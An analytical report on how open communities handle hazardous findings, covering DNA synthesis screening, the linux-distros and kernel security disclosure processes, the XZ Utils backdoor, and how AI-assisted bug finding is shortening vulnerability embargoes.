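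Two teams from the University of Lethbridge in Canada took concerns about DNA screening to the industry that could fix it. In 2013, one team wondered whether a technique it was developing could hide a harmful sequence from the companies that make DNA to order. It contacted members of the industry's screening consortium, and two companies tested the technique and detected the sequences. In 2017, another team tried a different kind of disguise. Five companies agreed to test it, and none detected the sequences. The team shared its results with the consortium and worked with it to strengthen the screening, a process similar to coordinated disclosure in software.

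The rule for new dangers that nobody can fix is harder to apply. iGEM "discourages" discussion of them but doesn't ban it, and students who have spent months on a project naturally want to present what they found. Somebody must also decide which part of the rule applies, and the reviewers Greene and colleagues studied gave the same iGEM projects very different risk ratings. Most importantly, iGEM has to hear about the finding before the team publishes it. The safety forms make this more likely because the staff and committee already know what each team is working on, while the moderators of an open chat server have no such warning.

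Even so, an open community could adopt most of the rule right away. It is short, it lets members discuss a large class of risks, and it makes secrecy depend on whether anyone can deal with the danger. A volunteer-run server would have to add a named contact who knows whom to inform.

### Checks by DNA suppliers

Many biological projects depend on synthetic DNA, which companies make to a sequence the customer specifies. Suppliers can therefore do some of the vetting that community labs do not. The largest companies began to coordinate in 2009, when they formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members supply about 80% of the synthetic DNA used in research, according to *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity*.

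In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, the chief executive of the synthetic DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, describes how it screens orders. The company compares each order with databases of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

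Supplier checks on customers are poorly suited to community biology. Consortium members and some other suppliers agreed to ship only to valid business locations and to refuse home addresses and post office boxes. A community lab with its own premises can meet that condition, and in most labs the directors approve what members buy, so the supplier in effect relies on the lab to check its members. Someone working at home has no lab to vouch for them. But experimenters told Mehlman and colleagues that suppliers did not verify whether a business address was genuine, so the policy may inconvenience honest hobbyists more than it stops a determined person.

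The consortium's screening also doesn't cover the roughly one-fifth of the supply that comes from other companies, and a customer turned away by one company can try another. No US law requires companies to screen, according to ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a briefing from an advocacy group that wants such a law. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes loses a sale, and Gammack warns that a provider that skips it may win the business.

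Databases of known threats also work less well against sequences that AI tools have redesigned to look unfamiliar while keeping a harmful function, as researchers confirmed in 2025. Gammack adds that a customer might split a worrying design into pieces that each look harmless.

Even when a sequence is not disguised, it can be unclear whether it belongs in a database. Governments mostly list dangerous species and leave companies to work out which sequences matter. Closely related species share many nearly identical genes, so a gene from an unlisted organism may do the same thing as one from a listed organism. In 2018 an iGEM team wanted to import from Canada a gene that has close counterparts in both a listed and an unlisted bacterium. After a literature review and a consultation with Canadian biosecurity officials, iGEM's committee could not establish whether export controls applied. The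 team bought the gene from a supplier in the European Union, where the question did not arise.

American legislators have proposed making screening compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 on 29 January, with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, as co-lead (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require providers to screen both orders and customers. It would also create a federal list of sequences of concern, subject providers to audits, and allow civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations (PolicyRisk, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*). The bill's findings describe screening as a stopgap while the government develops a broader system.

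Congress has not passed the bill to make DNA synthesis screening compulsory. On 3 June a group of life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials called for compulsory screening in a letter that the trade magazine GEN reprinted. The *Open Letter* (2026) also calls for makers of DNA synthesis machines to screen requests, since a laboratory with its own machine may not need to order from a supplier. It asks that providers keep records so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past the first check. Gammack, who signed the letter, was still urging Congress to act in a later article. California is considering similar requirements in Assembly Bill 1864, but a customer could get around a state law by ordering from elsewhere.

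Universal screening would make some leaks less dangerous, because a reader who learned of a harmful sequence from a mailing list would still have to get somebody to make it. But a newly discovered sequence may not resemble anything in the databases, and companies would not know to refuse it until somebody told them. Coordinated disclosure would therefore suit such a finding, with suppliers hearing of it first.

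### A record with few tests

The safety record of community labs looks good. Mehlman and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there were no reports of dangerous lapses, and judged self-regulation adequate for the time being. Some biohackers have injected themselves with homemade genetic treatments, sometimes on a livestream, but they did this outside community labs and apparently without serious harm. Kuiken, who had worked with iGEM and DIY biologists for nearly a decade, acknowledges missteps and stunts but says there have been no pandemics or environmental disasters.

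None of these accounts includes a documented case of a community lab member making a hazardous discovery and having to decide whether to publish it. The norms may have prevented trouble, or hard cases may hardly ever have come up. The second explanation is quite plausible, because most labs stay at the lowest containment level, and one of Eireiner's Canadian interviewees said the movement had produced some education and some equipment but no breakthroughs. Cases may also have gone unreported, since a lab that quietly handled a dangerous result would have good reason not to publicize it.

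Even a perfect record would prove little if it covered only a few cases. Suppose community labs have faced ten hazardous findings and handled all of them well. If their norms failed 26% of the time, they would still have about a 5% chance of such a record (0.74^10). A clean record over a hundred findings would be much stronger evidence, because even a 3% failure rate would produce one only about 5% of the time.

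iGEM has had more practice. It told the biodefence commission that its teams generate potentially hazardous information every year, and the Lethbridge students' work led to better screening. However, people involved in the competition wrote most of the published accounts, and they naturally chose instructive cases. A team that ignored advice to keep quiet, or a hazard that neither the students nor the reviewers noticed, would be much less likely to appear in them.

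## A small closed group inside an open community

Open-source security has had far more practice with hazardous findings than community biology. Openwall, a free-software security project, runs private mailing lists for makers of operating systems, which received 139 reports in the first ten months of 2026. Anyone may look for flaws, report them, and discuss them afterwards on the public oss-security list, and only the few people who receive the reports before publication are vetted.

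The main private list, linux-distros, had representatives from 21 Linux distributions in 2025, including Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu, Amazon and Microsoft. A companion list adds four non-Linux systems. A flaw in one shared component can affect all the distributions, and each has to build and test its own update. With a few days' warning, they can have their updates ready when users and any attackers first hear of the flaw.

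An earlier list, vendor-sec, did the same job from 1997 until March 2011, when its moderator announced in *Vendor-sec hosting and future of closed lists* (Meissner, 2011) that an intruder had broken into the server, probably in January, and had likely read the list's mail. Meissner also estimated that 80 to 100 people received the mail, so a leak by a member was always possible, and asked whether a closed group was still worth having. The intruder read the announcement too and by the next day, Meissner reported, had gone back in and destroyed the server's installation, which ended vendor-sec. The linux-distros server encrypts each message separately for every member.

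### From private report to public post

Suppose a researcher finds a serious flaw in a program that most distributions include. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* suggests telling the program's developers first, so that the distributions have a fix. The researcher then emails the list with "[vs]" in the subject line. This tag filters out spam and shows that the sender has read the policy. The email must propose a publication date no more than 14 days away. If nobody replies within 48 hours, the researcher should write again.

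Openwall asks people to send minor or already public flaws straight to oss-security. It also asks reporters to consider what a distribution could do with the information before the publication date. Openwall generally treats a flaw as public once a fix is in a public code repository, with a few exceptions for fixes that do not look like security work.

The members divide up the work. According to the 2025 version of Openwall's page, Oracle checks that new reports and their disclosure dates meet the rules, Red Hat develops fixes, and Ubuntu tests them and looks for related mistakes. Amazon watches public channels in case the flaw leaks or somebody else finds it. Gentoo reminds everyone when the disclosure date is near.

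On the disclosure date, the reporter must post the flaw to oss-security with enough detail for people outside the private list to fix it, though the reporter may hold back a working exploit for a while. Small distributions and companies that build their own systems therefore don't have to wait for a member to explain the problem. Further discussion then moves to the public list, and anyone who wants to keep a follow-up secret has to propose a new date and start again.

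### Who can join

The list's administrator, who posts as Solar Designer, published the admission rules in June 2017 in *accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists*. An applicant must have a public record, going back at least a year, of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. A distribution that takes months to release a fix gains little from a week's warning, so admitting it would add a possible source of leaks and protect almost nobody. Distributions that only rebuild another distribution's packages usually don't qualify either, since they would have to wait for that distribution's update anyway.

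The applicant must also have users outside its own organisation. The rules give no reason for this, but without it, any large company could assemble an in-house system and get early warnings for its own machines. When someone from a firm that described itself as one of China's largest cloud providers asked to join in 2023, Solar Designer pointed to the same criteria and invited a public application.

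Applicants must take part in the public community and at least follow oss-security. Every flaw on the private list is eventually posted there, so a distribution that ignores the public list has no use for advance notice. Members must also contribute work. Before 2017, most of the list's chores were "everyone's and thus no one's responsibility" and often fell to the administrator. Assigning each chore to a named distribution also shows which members are still paying attention.

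Finally, at least one of the applicant's people needs someone to vouch for them, either an existing member or a person with no connection to the applicant who has been active on oss-security for years. The newcomer can then vouch for colleagues. The rules do not require a background check or an institutional post, so a volunteer project such as Debian can qualify on the same terms as Microsoft.

Applications to join the linux-distros list go to oss-security, where anyone can object. In October 2023, Solar Designer applied on behalf of the Rocky Linux security team at a company called CIQ. Neal Gompa, who works on several other distributions, argued that Rocky merely rebuilt another system, had not always released updates promptly, and relied on public community groups that could not keep secrets. Solar Designer replied that CIQ also maintained versions with its own fixes, and other participants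 named public projects that do keep secrets. A member from Oracle supported the application. In *linux-distros list membership application*, Solar Designer (2023) then summarised the arguments and admitted the team.

It would have been better for someone else to make that decision. But Gompa's objections and the replies are all in a public archive, so outsiders can judge whether the administrator treated them fairly, which they could not do with a private admissions committee.

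### What members may do with a secret

A member may share a report only with people on its own distribution's team who need it to fix the flaw, and those people must first accept the same terms. The member may not tell customers or the rest of the company, hint at the flaw in public, or release an unexplained fix early. In rare, extreme cases, the member may quietly protect the infrastructure that its users' security most depends on.

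This can require people to keep their roles in different projects separate. In *linux-distros application*, a thread from 2024, volunteers from a CentOS group who also worked on Fedora promised not to take part in the list on Fedora's behalf and not to discuss secret flaws with anyone outside the list. Other members cannot check whether volunteers keep such a promise.

A member that causes a leak must immediately tell the reporter and the list, investigate how far the information spread, and say how it will prevent another leak. Prompt notice lets the group publish early, before attackers have had much time to use the flaw. The policy sets no penalty. It deals well with accidents, since an honest member has little reason to hide one, but it can do very little about someone who leaks on purpose.

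### The kernel security team

The developers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, handle secrets quite differently. They have had a security team since 2005, according to Kroah-Hartman, a member from the start, in *Linux Kernel Security Demystified* (2023). Someone who finds a flaw writes to the maintainers of the affected code and usually copies in the team, which helps the maintainers fix it. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, states, "Our only interest is in getting bugs fixed." The team gives Linux distributions no advance notice, and it doesn't sign non-disclosure agreements because it is not a formal body.

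It also tries to keep most bugs out of private channels. The private address is for urgent bugs that give an attacker a capability they shouldn't have on a correctly configured system, are easy to exploit and threaten many users. Most reports sent there are about ordinary bugs, which the developers prefer to discuss in public because a small closed group can test less and may overlook some of the ways people use the code. Anyone who is unsure whether a bug qualifies should still report it privately.

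The kernel team publishes the fix but keeps the report and the discussion confidential permanently, unless the reporter agrees to release them, whereas linux-distros requires the details to be published. Any delay the kernel team allows begins when a fix is ready, while the linux-distros deadline runs from the first message. A reporter who wrote to both at the same time might therefore have to publish a flaw that nobody had fixed. For this reason, the kernel documentation tells reporters not to contact linux-distros until the maintainers have accepted a fix, and Openwall's policy says the same.

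Relations between the groups have not always been good. An older version of the Linux kernel documentation offered the team's help in coordinating with linux-distros. A later version said the list's rules "do not contribute to actually fixing any potential security problems". Tarreau (2023), in *Documentation*, softened the text in October 2023 after linux-distros relaxed its rules to suit the kernel. Kroah-Hartman is still opposed. Writing as Greg KH (2026), in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, he said he didn't want anyone to contact the list, because it "only causes more problems than it is worth".

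### The dispute over advance notice

That argument followed Copy Fail, a kernel flaw that researchers published in April 2026 before the major distributions had updates ready. In a social media thread, *So CopyFail CVE-2026-31431 is a thing*, Kroah-Hartman wrote that "all early-disclosure lists are leaks", and asked why governments would otherwise allow them. His remark about governments is a suspicion rather than a documented leak, so the vendor-sec break-in is better evidence for his view.

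He also asked why linux-distros should get a warning that everyone else who depends on Linux would not. *For Linux kernel vulnerabilities, there is no heads-up to distributions* quotes a post in which he said the kernel team could not give anyone advance notice without having to tell everyone about everything. He said this was the only policy that legal and government agencies had agreed to.

A participant called zmanion in the social media thread suggested a compromise where either the kernel team or the reporter would give linux-distros a week's notice of clearly serious flaws. The major distributions cover most users, and if the information leaked, the outcome would be no worse than if nobody had told the distributors.

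This is right about a leak that people detect, since the reporter can then publish at once. An undetected leak could be worse than no notice at all, because attackers would know about the flaw before users knew they were in danger. The vendor-sec intruder may have read the list's mail for about a month. A one-week limit reduces the harm from such a leak but doesn't eliminate it.

Even so, it matters how often a list leaks. If each of the 139 reports in 2026 had an independent 1% chance of leaking, there would be about a 75% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.99^139). Kroah-Hartman would then probably be right that the list leaks, but on average only one or two reports would leak, and distributions could safely prepare for the rest. The real rate is hard to know because someone can read the mail without leaving any sign.

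Giving no notice has drawbacks too. Tarreau said he now leaves unneeded details out of the notes that accompany code changes, to protect users from attackers who read them. Yves-Alexis Perez of Debian pointed out that this also hides security fixes from the distributions, which miss some of them without a warning. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Obenour, 2026) continued that exchange. Kroah-Hartman answers that distributions should follow the kernel's stable releases, which already contain the fixes. Several distributions prefer to keep an older kernel and add selected fixes, so they need to know which ones matter. Much of the dispute is about whether the kernel developers should have to accommodate that choice.

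In 2023 kernel developers discussed creating their own closed list. The security team would have chosen its members, written its rules, and notified it once a fix was ready for distributions to test. Kosina thought this might work, though it would be a little inconvenient for distribution staff, who would have to follow another set of rules. The new list would have ended the conflict over deadlines, but Kroah-Hartman's worries about leaks and fairness would still have applied.

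### XZ Utils and the limits of earned trust

Both groups give people access based on past work. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools, showed that an attacker can do good work for years to gain that access.

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils for years as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, harmless improvements. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) recounts that in 2022 other accounts started complaining that the project was too slow and pressing Collin to hand it over. These accounts were probably fakes, created to push him into giving Tan more control. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Tan might take on a bigger role. By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly and, as The Intercept (2024) noted, without anyone else's approval.

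In February 2024, more than two years after the first contribution, Tan added a hidden backdoor that would let an attacker run commands on affected machines without logging in. Collin, posting as Larhzu (2024), confirmed that Tan created and signed both releases that contained it. Tan had access only to the parts of the project hosted on GitHub, so Collin still controlled the main website and the original code repositories. He published clean releases at the end of May.

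Andres Freund, who found the backdoor, was not a security researcher. He noticed that remote logins on some test systems were using too much computing power and traced the problem to XZ. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) explained that he did not report it to the project because someone there appeared to be involved. Telling the developers is the usual first step, but here it could have warned the attacker. Freund instead told Debian's security team and then the private distributions list.

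The list's members kept the finding secret for one day. In the same thread, Solar Designer (2024) wrote that some members had wanted to publish immediately, and that the delay was a compromise. The delay let distributions withdraw the bad version and prepare advisories, so their users could install an update when the news came out. The members also did not know how the attacker would react, and other organisations, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, were already making plans.

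Ormandy (2024) disagreed, arguing that people could have protected themselves in many ways without an official update and that a few hours can make a difference. Anderson (2024) thought the members had handled this case acceptably, but agreed that people outside the list were also at risk. Ormandy's objection is stronger here than for an ordinary flaw, because the backdoor was already installed on some machines and at least one attacker knew how to use it. Waiting one day while distributions removed the bad version was probably a reasonable compromise, but waiting two weeks would have been very hard to defend.

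Jia Tan could have met several of the linux-distros criteria, with more than a year of useful public work and a respected maintainer who might have vouched for the persona. But inventing a distribution with real users would be much harder. An attacker could instead join the security team of an existing member, since one admitted person can vouch for others. Someone who only copied secret reports might never be caught, whereas the xz backdoor left evidence in published files and slowed down people's computers.

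The kernel's procedure has a similar weakness, because it trusts all official maintainers with reports about their own code. On 20 March 2024, nine days before the backdoor became public, Collin proposed listing Tan as a maintainer of the kernel's XZ code. If the backdoor had stayed hidden and the kernel developers had agreed, Tan could have received private reports of flaws in that code. Kroah-Hartman defends the procedure, arguing that maintainers already control the code and can fix it fastest, while a tiny group doing all the work would be slower and less secure overall. Requiring a record of good work is still useful, since building one took this attacker more than two years, but nobody can tell from that record what a person intends to do next.

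### What a closed group needs

Members of the closed group must be able to act on what they learn. After one disclosure in 2017, Hanno Böck complained that, as far as he could see, only Gentoo had prepared an update and released it straight away. In *Why send bugs embargoed to distros?*, Polyak (2017) replied that Arch Linux had tested the fix in advance and released it about 20 minutes after the news. Seletskiy (2017) added that CloudLinux had used the time to check for side effects and gave most customers the fix a day later. The advance notice therefore helped some members more than Böck had realised, but telling a member that prepares nothing only adds to the risk of a leak. For the same reason, a private channel of senior volunteers would be the wrong place to send a jailbreak unless it included somebody who could get the model changed.

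A closed group also needs a deadline for disclosure. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates reports for a large open-source project, wrote in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* (2023) that before the project set one, developers left some privately reported flaws unfixed, or did not even investigate them, for years. The project decided it was better to make the flaws public eventually, so that people would at least know about them and could perhaps help.

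People outside the group also need to be able to check its work. Openwall publishes monthly figures on reports and how long they stayed secret, and anyone can read the membership debates and the reporters' public posts. Openwall also intended to release the private messages after a delay, but for technical reasons it has not done so. Outsiders therefore can't read the discussions in which members decided that it was necessary to keep flaws secret for as long as they did.

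## Time limits on secrecy and the problem of parallel discovery

The members of linux-distros may keep a flaw secret for at most two weeks, and most organisations that coordinate disclosure set some limit. A developer with a hundred public bugs to fix has little reason to start on one that nobody knows about, which is why private reports to Stanley's project sat untouched for years. With a deadline, the finder also knows when they may publish, whatever the developer would prefer. A deadline also limits how long users are exposed to anyone else who has found the flaw, since users can't protect themselves from a problem they don't know about.

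The most common limit is 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors that long, and so does Stanley's project. Openwall allows at most 14 days of secrecy on its private lists, prefers fewer than seven and regards one day as a reasonable minimum. The kernel developers usually hold back a finished fix for no more than seven days. These limits differ less than they appear to, because they are counted from different points.

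| Who sets the limit | Longest embargo | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days | When the vendor receives the report |
| linux-distros | 14 days | When the list receives the first message |
| Linux kernel security team | 7 days, or exceptionally 14 for a critical bug | When a fix is ready and the release process starts |

Suppose someone reports a kernel flaw on 1 March and the developers need three weeks to write a fix. Project Zero's 90 days would run from 1 March, but the kernel's seven days would run from 22 March. If the reporter waits for the fix before writing to linux-distros, as both groups ask, the linux-distros embargo would also start on about 22 March. The flaw could therefore stay secret for four or five weeks, although neither group allows an embargo of more than two weeks. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the only valid reason for holding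 back a finished fix is to leave time for testing and for large rollouts that need coordination.

### How long linux-distros keeps secrets

The 139 reports that Openwall's private lists received from January to October had a mean embargo of 8.62 days and a median of 6.73 (Openwall, 2026). The typical report therefore met the preference for an embargo of less than a week.

A few very long embargoes raise the mean. Without the seven longest, all over 26 days, it would be about 7.0 days. The longest lasted 57.65 days and concerned a report on boot software that eventually appeared on oss-security with "AI slop" in the subject line. Another report was withdrawn by its reporter and reached the public list after 42 days. In two more cases, details appeared elsewhere after 6 and 11 days, but nobody posted them to oss-security until weeks later. Other embargoes ran far past their planned end dates,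 apparently because people forgot about them.

The lists received 44 reports in the first seven months of 2025, with a mean embargo of 7.17 days and a median of 7.01 (Openwall, 2025). They received 91 in the same months of 2026, about twice as many, while the typical embargo hardly changed. The number of flaws probably grew even faster, because one report can cover many. The developers of BIND, a widely used DNS server, gave notice of one flaw in January and fourteen in September, and a single October message from the curl project covered 24.

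The medians for September and October 2026, 2.14 and 5.03 days, were the lowest of the year. But September had only nine reports, and Openwall had not added figures for November by 5 December, so it is too early to call this a trend.

Most of these embargoes held. By the planned and actual dates in Openwall's table, only about five of the 139 ended a day or more early. That is a better record than talk of the death of embargoes would suggest. But the table covers only public disclosures, so it would not include an attacker who found one of the flaws during the embargo and kept quiet.

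### A rough model of parallel discovery

The main argument for short embargoes is parallel discovery, in which several people independently find the same flaw at about the same time. As a simplified illustration of how the risk grows, suppose that other finders appear at random, on average one every m days. The chance that at least one appears during an embargo of T days is then 1 − e^(−T/m).

| Average gap between finders (m) | 1-day embargo | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
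|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 0.3% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 22% |
| 90 days | 1% | 7% | 14% | 28% | 63% |
| 30 days | 3% | 21% | 37% | 63% | 95% |
| 7 days | 13% | 63% | 86% | 99% | almost 100% |

Ninety days of secrecy is a tolerable risk if others find a flaw about once a year, but if they find it about once a week, even a 14-day embargo will probably fail to keep it secret.

But most finders are not attackers. If one in ten is, and a finder appears every seven days on average, an attacker appears every 70 days on average. The chance of an attacker appearing within 14 days is then 18%, compared with 86% for any finder. These estimates also assume that finders arrive steadily and independently, but in practice they come in bursts. A new AI model gives thousands of people the same tool on the same day, and news of one flaw leads researchers to examine nearby code.

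Nobody knows the right value of m, and it must vary a great deal between flaws. Parallel discovery is older than AI. In *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, jericho recalls a 2009 Windows flaw that at least six researchers found independently. More recently, the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let people buy goods from an online shop for free. According to Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI*, the shop replied that ten other people had reported it over six weeks. That is about one finder every four days, which gives a 96% chance of rediscovery within 14 days. But Anand chose the case because it was surprising, and a flaw in a shop's checkout is probably easier to find than one deep inside an operating system.

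Controlled tests give mixed results. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding such flaws. Each model was told which file to search. GPT-5.5 found two flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. The security company Aisle made the task easier by isolating the relevant code first. In a passage that jericho quotes, Aisle reported that all eight models it tried detected Mythos's best-known find, including a small model that costs very little to run.

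Both tests gave the models help that a real searcher would not have, so the claim that "anyone can find it" was exaggerated in May, at least for hard bugs. It may be less exaggerated now. In November, Anthropic reported that models had become much better at finding bugs over the previous several months and that it was seeing more rediscovery.

### Copy Fail

In the spring of 2026, two Linux kernel flaws led to a public argument about these worries. Both let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it.

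The security firm Theori found Copy Fail with an AI tool and reported it to the kernel security team on 23 March, according to CyberScoop. The flaw affected every mainstream kernel built since 2017. The kernel developers patched it on 1 April. Theori published the details and a working exploit on 29 April, 37 days after its report. The US cybersecurity agency CISA soon added Copy Fail to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

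CyberScoop wrote that the major distributions had issued patches by the time of publication. Other accounts contradict this, including Tom's Hardware, which reported that patches were not widely available. If the distributions were unprepared, they had still had enough time, because 28 days passed between the kernel fix and the announcement, twice the longest embargo that linux-distros allows. But Openwall's table has no entry for Copy Fail, so it seems that nobody warned the private list. A distribution that picks individual fixes for an older kernel could easily have missed this one's importance among thousands of ordinary changes. A longer delay would have done little to help distributions that did not know they needed to prepare.

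### Dirty Frag

The independent researcher Hyunwoo Kim quickly saw that the Copy Fail fixes were insufficient and shared a patch the same day. Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2026) explains in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* that Kim followed the usual practice for Linux networking code. Developers fix the bug in public without mentioning security, while a closed group learns why the change matters. Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported one of the two flaws that make up Dirty Frag nine hours after Kim did.

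Kim wrote to the private linux-distros list at 15:01 UTC on 7 May and proposed a five-day embargo. The fix was already visible in the kernel's public code, and Brad Spengler, who often links to such changes without comment, had linked to it. Another researcher, _SiCk, followed the link, worked out what the change was for, wrote an exploit and published it. Kim then declared the embargo broken and posted the details to oss-security at 18:59, just under four hours after writing to linux-distros. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* describes the major distributions hurrying to catch up.

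The Dirty Frag embargo failed because the fix was public, not because of a leak from a closed list or parallel discovery. According to jericho, _SiCk had no inside knowledge, and Chen reported the flaw instead of publishing it. The failure is strong evidence against relying on Openwall's exception for fixes that don't look like security work. Chen's report is better evidence about parallel discovery, since it suggests that an attacker could also have found the flaw within hours.

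A week later, another kernel flaw became public less than three and a half hours after it reached the linux-distros mailing list, although the reporter had proposed keeping it secret until 20 May.

Embargoes also broke long before AI could find bugs. jericho lists several cases, including the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre, where one vendor put fixes in a public repository and assumed nobody would recognise them. In 2023 Phoenix Technologies mistakenly published its advisory on the LogoFAIL flaws eight days early. The risk rises with the number of organisations involved, because any of them can make a similar mistake.

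### Can an AI model recognise a quiet fix?

A quiet fix works only if attackers overlook it among the many other changes to the code. To test this, Kaufman gave the Dirty Frag change to Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5.5 in Thinking mode and Claude Opus 4.7, and asked whether it looked like a security patch. All three answered yes when given the full change and its description. When Kaufman provided only the altered lines, Gemini's answer was a definite yes, ChatGPT's was probably yes, and Claude's was probably no.

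Kaufman ran each test once and warned readers not to compare the models on that basis. The tests also had no control group of ordinary changes, so a model that labelled every change a security fix would have got a perfect score. False alarms matter to someone scanning the whole kernel. If one change in 100 fixes a security flaw, and a model catches all of those but also flags 10% of the rest, only about one in eleven flagged changes will be a security fix.

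That might have protected the kernel when an expert had to read every flagged change, but an attacker can now ask a model to examine those eleven more closely. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Anil Madhavapeddy, who thinks that projects need to patch and release faster because AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit.

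### The argument over embargoes

On 28 April, the day before Theori published Copy Fail, Stanley wrote to oss-security about being "sorely tempted" to assume that others could trivially find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. The next day, Stanley (2026) gave three practical reasons for doing so in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. The project had so many reports that people were breaking embargoes by accident, sometimes before distributions had received enough warning. Developers were pasting secret reports into public AI services to cope with the work. Making the reports public would also let many more people help with the fixes.

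Some of Stanley's colleagues disagreed. They pointed out that certain business contracts forbid AI companies from training on customers' data, and that new data took about six months to reach a public model anyway, longer than the project's 90-day limit. They also thought "someone else could find this with the same model" was close to saying that anyone can find anything with enough time and money. The point about training addresses only one of Stanley's worries, because a second researcher with the same tool doesn't need to see the first one's report. The point about time and money fits the poor results in the May benchmark, but it gets weaker whenever models get cheaper or better.

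Stanley did not abandon embargoes, but continued to advise colleagues to avoid them unless they were necessary. The kernel developers went further and treat bugs found with AI assistance as already public. According to their documentation, which Willy Tarreau has helped to write, such bugs surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day". Alan Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle wrote in May that the maintainers of the DNS servers BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS also seemed to agree with Stanley.

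Even so, the BIND and Unbound developers kept sending private warnings to linux-distros through October, with embargoes of one to two and a half days. Kaufman favours such short embargoes and expects the useful length to keep falling. In Kaufman's view, long embargoes create a false sense that there is no hurry and limit who can work on the fix. Kaufman also argues that AI lets defenders make use of periods that would once have been too short.

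The DNS projects show that a couple of days can be enough when the developers have already written the fix and distributions only need to package it. They are weaker evidence that a couple of days from the first report is enough, because Openwall's figures exclude any time the developers spent on the fix beforehand.

That earlier stage is hardest for small projects. A volunteer with a full-time job might not open the message for a week, while a company's security staff would probably read it the same day. In the same thread, Lucas Holt argued that small projects still need embargoes, and that anyone who does go public should at least use their AI to draft a possible patch and include it. He thought that finding a flaw first did not entitle anyone to dump the work of fixing it on a stranger.

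*SoK* (2026), a review of research on AI and software flaws, supports Holt's concern. It reports that outside maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws reported to them in bulk, a problem that predates language models. Stanley's hope that a wider community will help is reasonable for a project with hundreds of contributors. But a library with one maintainer may have no such community, and immediate publication would then mostly help attackers. A fixed deadline has the same drawback if nobody writes a fix before it expires, although users can then at least decide to stop using the software.

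### Shorter deadlines since the summer

By November 2026, two large groups that find software flaws had decided that 90 days was too long. Since 2021, Project Zero had given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If they met the deadline, it waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the update. In July 2025 it also began a trial of announcing each report within about a week. The notice names the vendor, the product and the deadline (Willis, 2025).

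Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that Project Zero would drop the extra 30 days it had allowed between a fix and publication. It now publishes every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The limit will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. At first, the change gives some vendors less time before publication and others more. Details of a flaw fixed on day 85 used to come out on day 115, and details of one fixed on day 47 used to come out on day 77. Both would now come out on day 90.

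Silvanovich gives parallel discovery as one reason for the change. Another is that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that the extra 30 days protected nobody. A third is workload. The team now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with vendors over each one.

The vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that an immediate cut would expose users to flaws with no fix. They also warned that developers might fix Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones, or stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. Project Zero is therefore phasing the change in. It can still make exceptions when a delay would help prevent widespread harm from publication, but its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* records only five in 12 years.

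Three days after Silvanovich's announcement, the AI company Anthropic cut its own 90-day limit. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets new limits from 1 January 2027 of 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest. Anthropic will agree to longer periods for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure. Both organisations keep a seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using.

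Anthropic gives developers less time for serious flaws, while Silvanovich argues that severity has no effect on how likely an attacker is to find a flaw. That holds in the model above, where m does not depend on how much damage a flaw could do. But severity affects how much harm a discovery causes, so there is a case for moving faster on the worst flaws. After a fix, Anthropic will still wait 30 days before sharing full technical details, the kind of delay that Project Zero has just abandoned as pointless.

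The evidence on that second question is mixed. Anand described building an exploit from a published fix in 30 minutes, which supports Project Zero's view, but it is only one example. *SoK* found no noticeable drop in the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack. Attackers may be slower than researchers to adopt these methods, or the fastest attacks may go unrecorded.

Vendors' past performance suggests that 30 days will be difficult. The Zero Day Initiative, which also reports flaws to vendors, allows 120 days. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, *SoK* found that the yearly median time from report to release, for flaws that vendors had fixed, stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026. But vendors may simply have used most of the time they were given. A well-staffed team can work much faster. In 2026, the Chrome browser's developers took a median of 36 to 45 days for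 outside reports and 16 to 26 days for those that credited an AI system.

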